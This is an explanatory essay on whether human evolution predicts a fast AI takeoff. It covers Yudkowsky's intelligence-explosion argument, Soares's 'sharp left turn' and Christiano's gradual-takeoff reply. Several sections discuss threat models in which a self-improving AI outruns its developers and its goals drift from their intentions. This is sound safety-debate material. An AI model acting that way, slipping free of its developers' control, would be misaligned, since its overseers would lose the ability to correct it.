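# Human evolution as a model for how AI might reach general intelligence

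## Evolution as a search that produced a learner

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many fields, including fields that played no part in shaping the learner. Humans are the only undisputed example. Natural selection produced them over millions of years without any plan, and they then went from the first farms to spacecraft in about 12,000 years, too short a time for their genes to change much. Some people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) infer that AI systems could make a similarly abrupt gain in ability during training. Others think the human gain had causes that AI development does not share.

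The forecast concerns takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A takeoff is fast or slow depending on how long it lasts, and smooth or sudden depending on whether ability climbs steadily or jumps. A takeoff of any length could be smooth or sudden. For example, one that lasts ten years could include a jump that happens in a week.

### A search without a designer

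*Not impressed by the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis* (2022) uses the eye to illustrate the school account of natural selection, which relies on little more than chance variation and inheritance. Through random mutation, a creature with poor eyesight has offspring that see slightly better. Those offspring survive a little longer and leave more young, which inherit the better eyesight, and some of the young see better still. Over a few hundred million years, these small gains add up to the eyes of cats, owls and humans.

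In computer science terms, evolution is a search through the set of possible genomes. Each organism is one trial, and its score is the number of its offspring that live to breed. Thousands or millions of trials run in parallel in each generation of a population. Mutations arise whether or not they would help, but the outcome is far from random because each generation descends mostly from the organisms that scored well in the one before.

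*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects a 2008 exchange between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky treats natural selection and human thought as two cases of optimization, by which he means hitting a small target in a very large space of possibilities. Car parts put together at random would almost never make something that travels, so a process that regularly produces cars must be optimizing. By this standard, natural selection has done a great deal of optimization. *The Selfish Machine*, following the biologist Richard Dawkins, calls it the only known natural mechanism that can produce functional complexity.

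Evolution is also very slow. In a textbook calculation, a new mutation raises its carrier's expected number of offspring by a fraction *s*, say 1%. Its chance of surviving the first generations, when a single accident can remove every copy, is about 2*s*, or 2%. A mutation that does survive needs roughly (2/*s*) × ln(2*N*) generations to spread through a population of *N* animals. With *N* at 10,000, that comes to about 2,000 generations, or 50,000 years for humans. A larger population produces more mutations, but Yudkowsky, who says he has not done the mathematics, guesses that the speed of adaptation rises only with the logarithm of population size, up to a ceiling.

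Many mutations can spread at the same time, at least in species that reproduce sexually, but a mutation that helps only in combination with another can spread only after the other becomes common. If one animal in a thousand carries gene A, and gene B is useful only alongside A, then B benefits about one in a thousand of its carriers and selection hardly acts on it. Once nearly every animal has A, B benefits nearly all its carriers and can spread. A complex organ therefore evolves in sequence, and each step has to be useful when it appears, regardless of what it might make possible later. Yudkowsky applies this point to sex, which probably speeds up evolution. That benefit cannot explain how sex evolved, because any new trait has to provide an advantage within the next couple of generations or die out.

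### The learner inside the search

This search produced, among other things, animals with brains that learn, so biology contains two processes of improvement, one inside the other. The outer search is the slow process that shapes a learner. In biology, it is natural selection acting on genes over generations. The inner learner is the system that the outer search produces, which learns by its own faster process. In biology, it is a brain during one lifetime. Genes supply the brain's architecture, meaning the layout and learning rules that a brain or network starts with. For example, a child inherits a capacity for language but has to learn French.

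The inner process runs far faster than selection. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, supposes that a brain makes two learning updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion updates for each round of selection. The update rate is an unmeasured placeholder, but any plausible rate leaves a gap of many orders of magnitude.

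For most animals the gap has made little difference to the long run. A cat learns all its life, and then, as Yudkowsky puts it, the information "is thrown away" when the cat dies. What reaches the next generation is a slight shift in which genes are common. (This is a simplification. Chimpanzees pick up nut-cracking from other chimpanzees, and many young birds learn their songs from older ones, but such traditions have not piled up into anything like a technology.)

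Humans go further than other animals in self-bootstrapping, which means using the abilities they have to gain new ones without waiting for evolution. A child who has learned to read can learn chemistry from a book. People who could grind lenses built telescopes, and Galileo used one to discover moons circling Jupiter. Humans also pass much of what they learn to their successors, who improve on it, and several writers think this cumulative culture explains most of the human rise. By Yudkowsky's estimate, natural selection needs millions of years to produce a complex new design, whereas a human programmer can produce a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

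### Where AI training fits

AI development has a similar nested structure, but with more layers. A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine what output the network gives for each input. Researchers choose the architecture, the training data and a measure of error. Then gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols, each step replaces the weights *w* with

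*w* − η∇*L*(*w*)

where *L* is the error, ∇*L* (the gradient) is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. This already differs from natural selection in one respect. A mutation is a guess, and only the fate of its carriers reveals whether it was a good one, whereas the gradient supplies a direction for every weight at every step.

After training, a model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it. A language model can still get better at a task within a session by drawing on earlier text in that session. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it doesn't change the weights. The improvement is lost when the session ends unless someone saves the text.

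AI development has researchers, gradient descent, a trained model and learning within a session, while biology has only selection and lifetime learning. The comparison doesn't settle which parts correspond, and the main writers match them differently. Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, compares the training of an AI with the selection of apes for reproductive success. Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence), compares a genome with the program code that engineers write. Pope says that a true counterpart of evolution would be an automated search over many designs that trains and deletes a fresh learner at every step. In 2008 Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that rewrites its own source code, which has no close biological parallel.

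| Mapping | Counterpart of natural selection | Counterpart of the genome | Counterpart of learning in one lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training as evolution (Soares) | Gradient descent or another automated training method | The weights that training sets | Whatever learning the trained model does by itself, for instance within a session |
| Code as genome (Byrnes) | The engineers | The code for training and running the model | The training run |
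| Design search as evolution (Pope) | An automated search over designs | The design on trial | One training run, starting from scratch |
| Self-rewriting AI (Yudkowsky) | Human programmers at first, then the AI itself | The AI's source code | The AI's own problem-solving, including its work on its own design |

If training a neural network corresponds to evolution, the counterpart of the human brain is something that forms inside the network and learns faster than gradient descent does. If training corresponds to a single lifetime instead, the fast learner is gradient descent itself, which AI developers have used for years.

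### From the last common ancestor to science

The dates and volumes below are approximate. The older ones are based on a modest number of skulls, and the ranges for successive species often overlap.

| Years ago | Event | Typical brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 8 million | Last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees | 350 to 400, judging by living chimpanzees |
| 3 to 4 million | *Australopithecus*, a small-brained upright walker | 400 to 550 |
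| 2 to 2.5 million | Early members of the genus *Homo*; regular use of stone tools | 550 to 700 |
| From 1.9 million | *Homo erectus* | 600 to 1,100 |
| 300,000 | Earliest known *Homo sapiens* | 1,300 to 1,450 |
| 12,000 | First farming | About 1,350, as today |
| 5,000 | First writing | No clear change |
| 400 | Modern experimental science | No clear change |

Brain volume more than tripled over roughly 250,000 generations, and nearly all of that growth came before farming began. Farming is about 480 generations old and modern science about 16. Both are short compared with the 2,000 generations that a mutation with a 1% advantage needs to spread. Genetic change was still possible in that time, since stronger advantages spread faster. The ability to digest milk in adulthood, for example, became common in several populations after people began keeping dairy animals. But new brain genes seem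 unlikely to account for most of the progress from the first villages to modern laboratories. Volume is only a rough guide to what a brain can do, and fossils preserve very little evidence of how these brains were organized.

### Three claims in one

Arguments from this history often run together three claims that need separate support:

1. A blind search can find general intelligence.
2. Once the search had found it, ability rose fast.
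3. AI development will repeat the pattern.

Soares writes that natural selection managed to "stumble into general intelligence with no understanding, foresight, or steering". He says that humans sharply changed the trends in such things as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. He expects that AI systems will at some point begin to work well far outside the conditions of their training, as humans did.

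Human evolution shows that a blind search can find general intelligence, but how likely it was to do so is much less clear. Anyone who can ask the question must live on a planet where the search succeeded, so we would see success on Earth whether the odds were good or terrible.

Whether ability then rose fast depends on the measure. Airspeed went from zero to supersonic in under half a century, while brain volume grew over millions of years and levelled off long before people could fly. Hanson also counts three transitions, the arrival of humans, farming and industry, that each raised the rate of growth by a similar amount. If he is right, the appearance of the human brain was not a uniquely large break.

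The prediction that AI will repeat the pattern, which is the one that matters for forecasting, also requires that whatever caused the human rise have a counterpart in AI development. Pope agrees that human ability rose sharply, but he denies that AI training contains the cause and concludes that evolution should carry no weight in forecasts of AI. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that the same standard would rule out nearly every argument from past cases whose mechanism we understand. Pope's rule seems right for someone who is certain of the mechanism and certain that AI lacks it, but someone who is 80% sure of both has reason to give the human case some weight. Giving up the analogy would not settle how fast AI will progress, since Pope himself thinks a fast takeoff could happen in other ways, such as through AI systems that do AI research.

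### How the debate developed

The idea of a runaway gain in machine ability is older than the argument from evolution. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". The evolutionary version developed in the 2008 exchange, in which Yudkowsky argued from the way human brains had outpaced natural selection and Hanson argued from the long record of economic growth. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how the AI researcher Paul Christiano took up Hanson's side. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano argued that a slow takeoff was more likely, but he gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance. By "slow" he meant that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. According to Richard Ngo's restatement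 in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Christiano held that human progress would have been much less abrupt if natural selection had favoured cultural ability all along. In 2022 Soares named the opposing view the "sharp left turn", in which AI capability suddenly spreads across many fields but the methods for keeping AI systems to their developers' intentions fail to carry over. Pope replied in 2023. The argument resumed in 2025 and 2026, with more attention to whether AI systems can judge their own ideas and keep building on the good ones.

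## The case that human evolution points to a fast AI takeoff

Five years after his exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky (2013) set out his side in a long technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He asked how much further improvement a mind gets from using its abilities to improve itself, which he called the returns on cognitive reinvestment. If the returns are large, an AI that can improve its own design might soon far exceed human ability, whereas if they are small, smarter machines would barely change the pace of progress. Nobody had measured the returns for AI, so he looked for clues in human evolution, the only known process that turned ape brains into human ones.

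### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

Yudkowsky borrows his terms from the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in a Chicago rackets court in December 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next round. After 50 rounds, a population of 100 neutrons falls below one if *k* is 0.9 but grows to about 11,700 if *k* is 1.1.

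The length of a round matters as much as *k* does. Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006, so the neutron count took about 1,155 rounds to double. Each doubling took two minutes because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that appeared only after a delay. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given the same *k* alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky uses the pile as a simple case of reinvestment in which the outcome depends on whether the return is above or below one, and says he is not arguing that minds behave like uranium. He describes three regimes.

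If *k* is below one, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". For many problems in computer science, each equal gain in performance requires exponentially more computing power. Suppose an AI puts an amount of work *w* into improving itself and gets back log(*w*). It adds that to its effort and gets log(*w* + log(*w*)), and so on. If *w* is 1,000 and the logarithms are natural, the successive returns are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so reinvestment adds almost nothing. In such a world, engineers could build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann and find that it was not worth the money, because a million copies would accomplish only a little more than one.

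If *k* is slightly above one, the result is "intelligence combustion". The world economy already behaves this way, as people reinvest what they discover and produce, and output has grown roughly exponentially for many decades. AI systems would join the economy as additional workers and speed up growth, but no single system would contribute more than a small fraction of the total. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who expected the economy's doubling time to eventually fall to between a month and a year.

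An "intelligence explosion" requires short rounds and a *k* well above one. An AI that rewrites its own code, or rents more computers, can reinvest its gains without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. Yudkowsky compares an investment that returns 100-fold in a year with one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour. The hourly one compounds to more than 6,000-fold over the year. He says the climb to superintelligence could take anywhere from seconds to years.

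He expects the explosion, and begins his defence with hominids, meaning here the human line since it split from chimpanzees. Natural selection cannot plan, and it worked in much the same way throughout the history of mammals. Yet he sees no sign that each improvement in hominid brains took ten times as long as the one before. If a process that cannot plan kept producing good returns, he argues, researchers who grow smarter as they work should do far better.

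### What bigger brains imply

In the summary he posted with his report, Yudkowsky concludes that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in better neural algorithms, meaning better ways of processing information. Selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus* had been enough, evolution would have reached humans much sooner than it did. He therefore warns against inferring from the fossils that, because a brain four times the size of a chimpanzee's produced a human, a computer four times larger should produce a similar leap.

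His own argument from brain size starts with the body's energy budget. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and a calorie used there cannot go to the immune system. In a species near equilibrium, the last calorie used by each organ should add about the same number of offspring. Otherwise, mutants that shifted energy to the organs where it added more offspring would spread.

Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work on 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking brings little benefit, the saved energy goes elsewhere and the brain shrinks. Similarly, a household that already has enough light can switch to efficient bulbs, keep its rooms as bright as before and pay a smaller bill. But if extra thinking is still valuable, the brain grows, because each additional bit of thinking now takes less energy. Economists call it the Jevons paradox when using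 a resource more efficiently raises total consumption of it.

Hominid brains grew about fourfold, and Yudkowsky infers from this that better algorithms raised the returns on brain tissue. This required that more neurons improve thinking and that better thinking increase the number of surviving offspring. He also argues that the evolutionary record refutes the claim that each step up in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware, because several million years of improvement did not require a brain a hundred times larger.

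Both conclusions seem reasonable but weak. The energy argument shows the direction in which returns moved but, as Yudkowsky admits, almost nothing about their size. A richer diet could also explain some of the growth. Many anthropologists think that meat and cooking gave human ancestors more energy to spare, which could have supported larger brains even without better algorithms.

Brain volume also stopped increasing and has changed little in 300,000 years. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people do now. The birth canal is one possible explanation, since a large head makes birth dangerous. Yudkowsky doubts that it set a hard limit, because many people have larger-than-average heads and their mothers survived. He accepts that selection for larger brains has not been strong in very recent evolution, and that the returns on thinking, or on additional neurons, may have levelled off.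 The halt in brain growth is a problem for an argument that relies on rising returns, but it matters less for AI if the limit came from childbirth or food, which do not constrain a data centre.

### Reading a trend off fossils

The claim that evolution did not slow down rests on the fact that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified" and raises the main objection himself, which is that the three species names are labels anthropologists put on points in a continuous record. If one interval lasted 3.2 million years and the next 1.8 million, we learn nothing about returns unless we also know how much more intelligent each species was than the last.

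He replies that throat shapes, tools and campfires seem to show ability rising in a straight line or somewhat faster. This is only an impression, because ability has no unit of measurement. Brain volume can be measured. Using the middle of each range in the table above, brains grew by about 120 cm³ per million years between *Australopithecus* and early *Homo*, and by about 385 cm³ per million years from then until the earliest *Homo sapiens*. On those figures the growth rate roughly tripled, though moving a date or choosing another point within a range changes the ratio a good deal. A University of Chicago article quoted in *Evolution of human intelligence* attributes the trend mainly to growth within populations of single species, and less to larger-brained species replacing small-brained ones, so the rise is not just a product of where anthropologists drew the lines between species.

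Growth may have sped up because selection on brains became stronger over time, rather than because returns on selection improved. Yudkowsky thinks selection almost certainly did become stronger, since competition between two humans depends much more on their brains than competition between two scorpions does. He therefore claims only that returns were roughly constant, and attributes the faster growth to stronger selection. This is enough for his argument, which only requires that returns did not fall steeply.

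He also argues that if they had fallen steeply, the leading species would have struggled to make each further gain and others would have had time to catch up. Chimpanzees, for example, should have reached a simple protolanguage while hominids were slowly developing full grammar. He contrasts human intelligence with venom and poison, which millions of species have without any one of them dominating. But *Homo sapiens* did have close competitors 100,000 years ago, including Neanderthals, Denisovans and other large-brained humans, and outlasted them all. In a contest with one survivor, a small lead in intelligence could have left the gap we see today.

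### What a mutation has to be worth

Someone who believes in steeply falling returns could still explain the short interval from *Homo erectus* to modern humans by supposing that selection on brains became a thousand times more intense. Evolution would then have packed a huge effort into a short time and got little for each unit of it. Yudkowsky answers with the two formulas from the previous section: a mutation has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading, and needs about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so. (He writes *N* where the earlier version has 2*N*, which makes little difference.)

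His example is a mutation with an advantage of 3% in a population of 500,000. The natural logarithm of 500,000 is about 13.12. Twice that is 26.24, and dividing by 0.03 gives 875 generations, or roughly 22,000 years at 25 years each. The chance that the mutation spreads at all is only 6%. Smaller advantages fare worse on both counts:

| Advantage *s* | Chance of spreading | Generations to spread | Years |
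|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 | 22,000 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,600 | 66,000 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 8,700 | 220,000 |
| 0.03% | 0.06% | 87,000 | 2.2 million |

If the supply of helpful mutations stays the same but each gives a tenth of the advantage, a tenth as many spread and each adds a tenth as much, so fitness rises a hundred times more slowly. Yudkowsky concludes that the benefit per mutation cannot have fallen sharply during hominid evolution, because evolution would nearly have stopped. He applies this reasoning even to the claim, in work he cites from 2007, that genetic change in humans sped up a hundredfold after farming began. If there was that much change, he argues, each mutation that spread still had to provide enough advantage to do so, and the total difference between chimpanzee and human minds may be large.

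The formulas describe one new mutation spreading from its first carrier to the whole population, but not all evolution works that way. Height, for example, depends on thousands of variants that many people already carry. Selection can shift such a trait within a few dozen generations by making many of the variants slightly more common, even if each one's advantage is far below 3%. Intelligence seems to have a similar genetic basis. The combined benefit of the changes still had to be substantial, but the minimum benefit needed from any single change is lower than in the example.

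A more serious problem is that *s* measures a mutation's effect on the number of offspring. Two mutations could each give a 3% advantage even if one greatly improved problem-solving and the other barely did. Yudkowsky himself notes that von Neumann, for all his ability, had one child. Yudkowsky's inference to AI requires knowing both how much brain changes improved thinking and how much better thinking increased the number of offspring, but the fossils and formulas are evidence only about the combined effect.

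Yudkowsky's argument is weaker if evolution rewarded small gains in intelligence out of proportion to how much they improved problem-solving. In runaway sexual selection, everyone prefers the mate who seems even slightly cleverer than the rest, so a tiny gain in intelligence brings many more offspring. Rivalry for status or allies could have the same effect. Brains might then have kept growing even as each improvement added less and less to what people could work out. An AI that predicts protein shapes gets no such bonus for being slightly better than other AIs. Yudkowsky accepts that such selection would weaken his argument, and says we should lower our estimate of the returns on intelligence to the extent that it took place. He still thinks it takes a "baroque interpretation" of the evidence to find diminishing returns in it. That seems too strong, because many proposed explanations for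 large human brains involve competition with other humans, which could have inflated the rewards in this way.

### Folding the curve in on itself

So far the argument concerns a brain that evolution improves. A clever *Homo erectus* did nothing to make the next mutation more useful. Yudkowsky then asks what happens if each improvement stays just as hard but the mind does the work of improving itself. He calls this "folding in" the curve.

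A small equation makes the difference clearer. Let *W* be all the effort that has gone into improving a mind so far, and let *f*(*W*) be the ability that results. Under a steady outside process, *W* grows at a constant rate. When the curve is folded in, *W* grows at a rate set by the mind's current ability:

d*W*/d*t* = *f*(*W*)

The result depends on the shape of *f*:

| Ability produced by effort *W* | With steady effort from outside | With the mind supplying the effort |
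|---|---|---|
| log *W* | Growth keeps slowing | Growth keeps slowing, a little less quickly |
| √*W* | Growth keeps slowing | Steady growth |
| *W* | Steady growth | Exponential growth |
| *W*² | Growth speeds up | Growth without limit in a finite time |

(In the fizzle example the AI reinvested only its returns from one fixed amount of work. Here it goes on working, so even with logarithmic returns its ability creeps upward. A real system would meet physical limits long before infinity.)

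Yudkowsky interprets hominid evolution as a straight line or slightly better, which puts a self-improving AI in the lower half of the table. He also gives a simpler example. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computer chips every 18 months, and then researchers who run on those chips take over. The next doubling takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and in theory they complete infinitely many doublings within three years of the start. He uses this only as an illustration, because he expects better algorithms to matter more than faster hardware.

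He predicts from the folded-in curve that a self-improving mind will either "bottleneck" or "break through". A weak mind stalls because its changes are too small to help it make the next ones, while a stronger mind breaks through because each gain speeds up the next. Some minds in between would improve slowly and steadily, but he expects that range to be narrow and any mind in it to be moving towards the breakthrough. In 2013 he counted every existing AI as stalled.

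The stall requires assuming that below some level, a mind's work on itself yields almost nothing. If the rate of improvement were simply proportional to ability, any starting ability would grow exponentially. The assumption is plausible, since a chess program cannot do computer science, but we cannot estimate that level from hominid history. The prediction also applies only to minds that improve without outside help. If humans and AI systems improve the next AI together, progress can be smooth for years without showing whether the AI could have improved on its own.

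Other critics object to using one curve for all levels of ability. Returns might be high well below the human level, low near it and different again above it, and they might vary between mathematics and biology at the same level. Progress could then surge while *k* is above one and stop when *k* falls below one. A forecast depends mainly on returns from about the ability of present AI systems upward, and evolution provides no data above the human level.

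Yudkowsky partly answers this objection by saying he knows of no reason why difficulty should rise sharply just past the point humans happen to have reached. He adds that human minds are clearly far from optimal. Most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and chess players rely on visual systems that evolved for spotting tigers. These points make a sudden barrier exactly at the human level unlikely. They are much weaker evidence against a gradual increase in difficulty, which would require no coincidence and could still make AI progress much slower than an intelligence explosion.

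Humans developed farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge or rewire their own brains. Yudkowsky treats this as a reason to expect more from AI, which could reinvest its gains in its own hardware and algorithms. He grants that part of the human lead may be a one-time gain from the ability to accumulate knowledge, though he doubts that humans have used up most of that gain. His argument therefore uses evolution as evidence of how hard it is to increase intelligence, but its claim about feedback rests on reasoning about a kind of mind that did not yet exist.

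### Why engineers might have an easier climb

Yudkowsky thinks human intelligence was harder for evolution to find than it is for engineers, because engineers can imagine how a whole design would fail and correct it before they build anything, while natural selection can only keep changes that help immediately. His example is the freely rotating wheel. Engineers were able to invent it, but it hardly appears in biology outside a few molecular machines inside cells, because half a wheel is useless to an animal. To convey how slow evolution is, he asks the reader to imagine that every 2% improvement to car engines since the Model T had needed a thousand generations to spread and had only a 4% chance of spreading at all.

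He concludes that a given improvement in intelligence should be easier for engineers to achieve than it was for evolution. He finds evolution's long head start less daunting given the calculation that even a gene with a 3% advantage takes 875 generations to spread.

He tests this conclusion by imagining that engineers take 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and another 90 to get from there to *Homo sapiens*. He would be astonished, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years to reach *Homo erectus* and less than two million more to reach *Homo sapiens*. He admits that engineers could progress differently, finding the early stages extremely easy and the last one only slightly easier than evolution did. But he thinks this is unlikely, since nothing we have observed points to that pattern. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain structure, and he compares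 human intelligence to icing on the chimpanzee cake.

A footnote to the same passage contains what now looks like the best objection. Yudkowsky writes that if the 80 and 90 years did come true, he would suppose engineers had matched the performance of *Homo erectus* without building anything like a *Homo erectus*, much as chess programs beat people without thinking like them. AI development has gone at least partly this way. Language models learned from human-written text to write essays and computer programs, which no *Homo erectus* could do. AlphaFold, a specialised system from DeepMind, largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020, though Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario uses that problem as a milestone for an AI whose intelligence has already risen a long way. When abilities arrive in a different order than they did in evolution, the short distance between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*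 no longer indicates how much work remains, which could be less or more than the evolutionary comparison suggests.

### Soares's sharp left turn

Soares's 2022 post draws on the same history, but its argument doesn't depend on self-improvement. Soares says that an AI could take a sharp left turn by redesigning itself, but that it wouldn't have to. Humans outperform the other animals even though they lack both the understanding and the control to redesign their own brains. According to *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, the post elaborates on a point in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*.

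Soares is interested in how far abilities carry over to new tasks. People reached the Moon with brains that evolution had shaped on other problems, without generations of selection for skill at rocketry. He guesses that some team will eventually have an AI that masters physics, bioengineering and psychology in the same way, with no specific training for its most skilled feats.

He explains this by arguing that good capabilities form "something like an attractor well", a state that a system tends to slide into from many starting points. Very different tasks reward the same habits of accurate and useful thinking, just as counting apples and counting coins require the same arithmetic. If developers train a system hard enough on enough tasks, it should acquire those habits and become good at many other tasks too. He thinks this is also why natural selection could produce general intelligence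 without selecting for it directly. By his account, humans have not fallen very far into the well, but far enough to separate them from chimpanzees. He argues that nothing comparable pulls an AI towards its developers' intentions.

The idea of an attractor gives a reason to expect general ability from many kinds of training, which Yudkowsky's returns curve does not. But AI could still approach an attractor slowly, and Soares relies on the human record to argue that the change would be abrupt. He lists the replies he usually hears: that natural selection was not optimizing very intelligently, that humans were not so far above the trend, and that the invention of culture made the difference and cannot do so again. He chooses not to argue with them in the post.

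Soares says that a technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, as might AI systems that pass certain levels of capability with no sharp turn, though he cannot specify the levels in advance. He acknowledges that current doubters may have no reason to change their minds until it is too late, and calls this an inconvenient property of his model. It also makes the model hard to test. A gradual spread of ability from one field to the next should still count somewhat against the model, because Soares predicts that much of the spread will come at once.

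### Thresholds in the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to human evolution in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the book's online supplement, answers "Probably." They accept that AI progress has been steady on some measures, such as the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, which the research organisation METR has found to rise roughly exponentially. But they argue that a smooth cause can have an abrupt effect, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Adding a little uranium can move *k*, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, from just below one to just above it. A reaction that would have died out then grows out of control, although each atom splits exactly as before.

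They think something similar happened to hominids. Human brains have the same main parts as chimpanzee brains, with no extra module for engineering, but are three or four times larger. Human ancestors' brains grew gradually. On another page of the supplement, *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, they add that someone who examined only the brains could hardly have told which would produce a society of monkeys and which a society that walks on the Moon. They think AI developers are equally unable to see a threshold coming.

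Unlike the earlier versions, this one answers the objection that steady progress in AI is evidence against a sudden takeoff. It also differs in emphasis from the 2013 report, according to which we can learn "very little" about size from the chimpanzee comparison, because most of the difference is almost certainly algorithmic. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares describe the human brain as "a larger and slightly upgraded version of the same hardware", and suggest that a model three or four times larger than today's might be enough. They add that it might instead take a new architecture and a decade of research.

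Their own notes on model size make the simple reading of the comparison less likely. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights, and an unofficial estimate puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion, about 1,200 times as many. This is equivalent to repeating the increase in brain size from chimpanzee to human five or six times. The models became much more useful over those four years, but no single increase of that size produced a gap in ability like the one between chimpanzees and humans. The numbers are only a rough guide because weights are not neurons, but they fit the 2013 view that size matters mainly in combination with better algorithms.

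The authors do not claim to know what the human threshold was. It may have been communication, or a grasp of abstract ideas that made communication worthwhile, or several abilities that all had to be good enough at once. They note that the threshold for AI may differ, since AI systems have had some knowledge of language and science from the beginning but lag behind early humans in abilities such as long-term memory. AI may improve abruptly when developers supply whatever it lacks, or when AI systems can build better AI systems. The second case would bring back the folded-in curve of 2013.

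Any amount of smooth progress could come before an unknown threshold, so this version of the argument does little to predict when a takeoff would happen. Yudkowsky and Soares use it mainly to argue for acting early, because there may be little time left once AI systems are visibly close to human ability. They also say that their main thesis does not need a fast takeoff, because they argue that AI systems that improved slowly until they surpassed humans would be just as deadly.

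*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* applies the human case more cautiously to values. It argues that love and friendship came from particular features of human evolution that gradient descent lacks, such as the mixture of cooperation and competition among hunter-gatherers who had to find mates. The rise in human ability may also have depended on particular features of evolution. One candidate is that natural selection rewarded having offspring, and for most of its history did little to favor minds that could do science.

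## The case that evolution was not selecting for general intelligence

Christiano's answer to the case for fast takeoff relies on this possibility. In *Takeoff speeds*, he argues that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, someone will work out how to build a slightly worse version, which will already transform the world. He doesn't think chimpanzees are a good counterexample, even though they are closely related to humans, have similar brains, and have not transformed the world. Natural selection never favoured chimpanzees for making technology, he argues, so their failure to make it is poor evidence about what a slightly weaker mind could do if someone built it to be useful. Ngo quotes the passage at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and names it the "changing selection pressures argument".

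### What selection rewarded in apes

A chimpanzee leaves more offspring if it is better at finding food, avoiding injury and handling rivals. These tasks overlap somewhat with science and engineering, and Christiano thinks this overlap is the only reason evolution eventually produced humans. But the overlap is small enough that a few simple changes might make a chimpanzee much better at designing tools or learning from others while hardly helping it leave more offspring.

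He gives two reasons why selection could neglect an ability that later became so valuable. Selection cannot favor a trait for its future benefits, and it acts on individuals. Intelligence has benefited groups of humans enormously, but a person who passes on knowledge gains very little by doing so.

What evolution rewards can also change quickly. When a species or its surroundings change, a skill that made no difference to survival may start to matter, and selection then improves it. Yudkowsky's own view that selection on hominid brains grew stronger fits this account. Christiano thinks nothing similar will happen to AI as a whole, because developers want useful systems from the start, but he grants that what gradient descent rewards often shifts this way within a single project.

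In an interview he went further, saying it was conceivable that a brain no cleverer than a crow's would far outperform humans at science and engineering if it were designed for them.

### Selecting on one measure and watching another

An invented example shows how a steady search can produce a sudden rise. An animal has two skills, foraging and teaching, and each round of selection adds one point to whichever skill would raise fitness, *F*, more. A point of foraging always adds 1 to *F*. A point of teaching adds nothing until foraging reaches 80, when the animals have time to spare for lessons. After that, it adds 1.2. Observers who record only teaching skill, *U*, see no change until foraging reaches 80, and then a rise of one point every round.

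| Round | Foraging | Fitness *F* | Teaching *U* | *U* if selection had favoured teaching all along |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 90 | 80 | 92 | 10 | 90 |
| 100 | 80 | 104 | 20 | 100 |

The observers see no progress for 80 rounds, then a rapid climb. The rate at which fitness improves barely changes, and teaching was no easier to improve at round 81 than at round 1. According to Christiano, people who compare chimpanzees with humans are in the observers' position, whereas AI developers' situation matches the last column because they select for what they want.

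The example assumes that teaching could have improved at any time. If no animal could learn to teach until its foraging reached 80, breeders who wanted teachers would have had to breed for better foraging first, and would have seen the same sudden climb. Much of the later dispute is about which assumption is closer to the truth.

Christiano also argues that the gap between chimpanzees and humans is limited evidence that intelligence is an exception to the gradual improvement of most technologies. The gap supports that view only to the extent that his own explanation for it was unlikely beforehand. Suppose his explanation had a one-in-three chance of being right and, if right, made a large gap nearly certain. Then a large gap had at least a one-in-three chance of appearing even if intelligence is an ordinary technology, so seeing one can favour the view that intelligence is an exception by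 at most three to one.

A reader objected to Christiano that John von Neumann's brain was about the size of anyone else's, yet he was far better than most people at the work that leads to new technology. Christiano replied that his argument still applies within our species, though less strongly, because evolution came closer to selecting humans for technical ability than it did chimpanzees. Comparing the spread in human ability with the spread in running speed, he suggested that getting from an ordinary person to von Neumann might be about as hard as making a car 50% faster. Successive 50% gains in the land speed record were only about eight years apart, and he admitted that this seemed to count against him.

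### The output-doubling test

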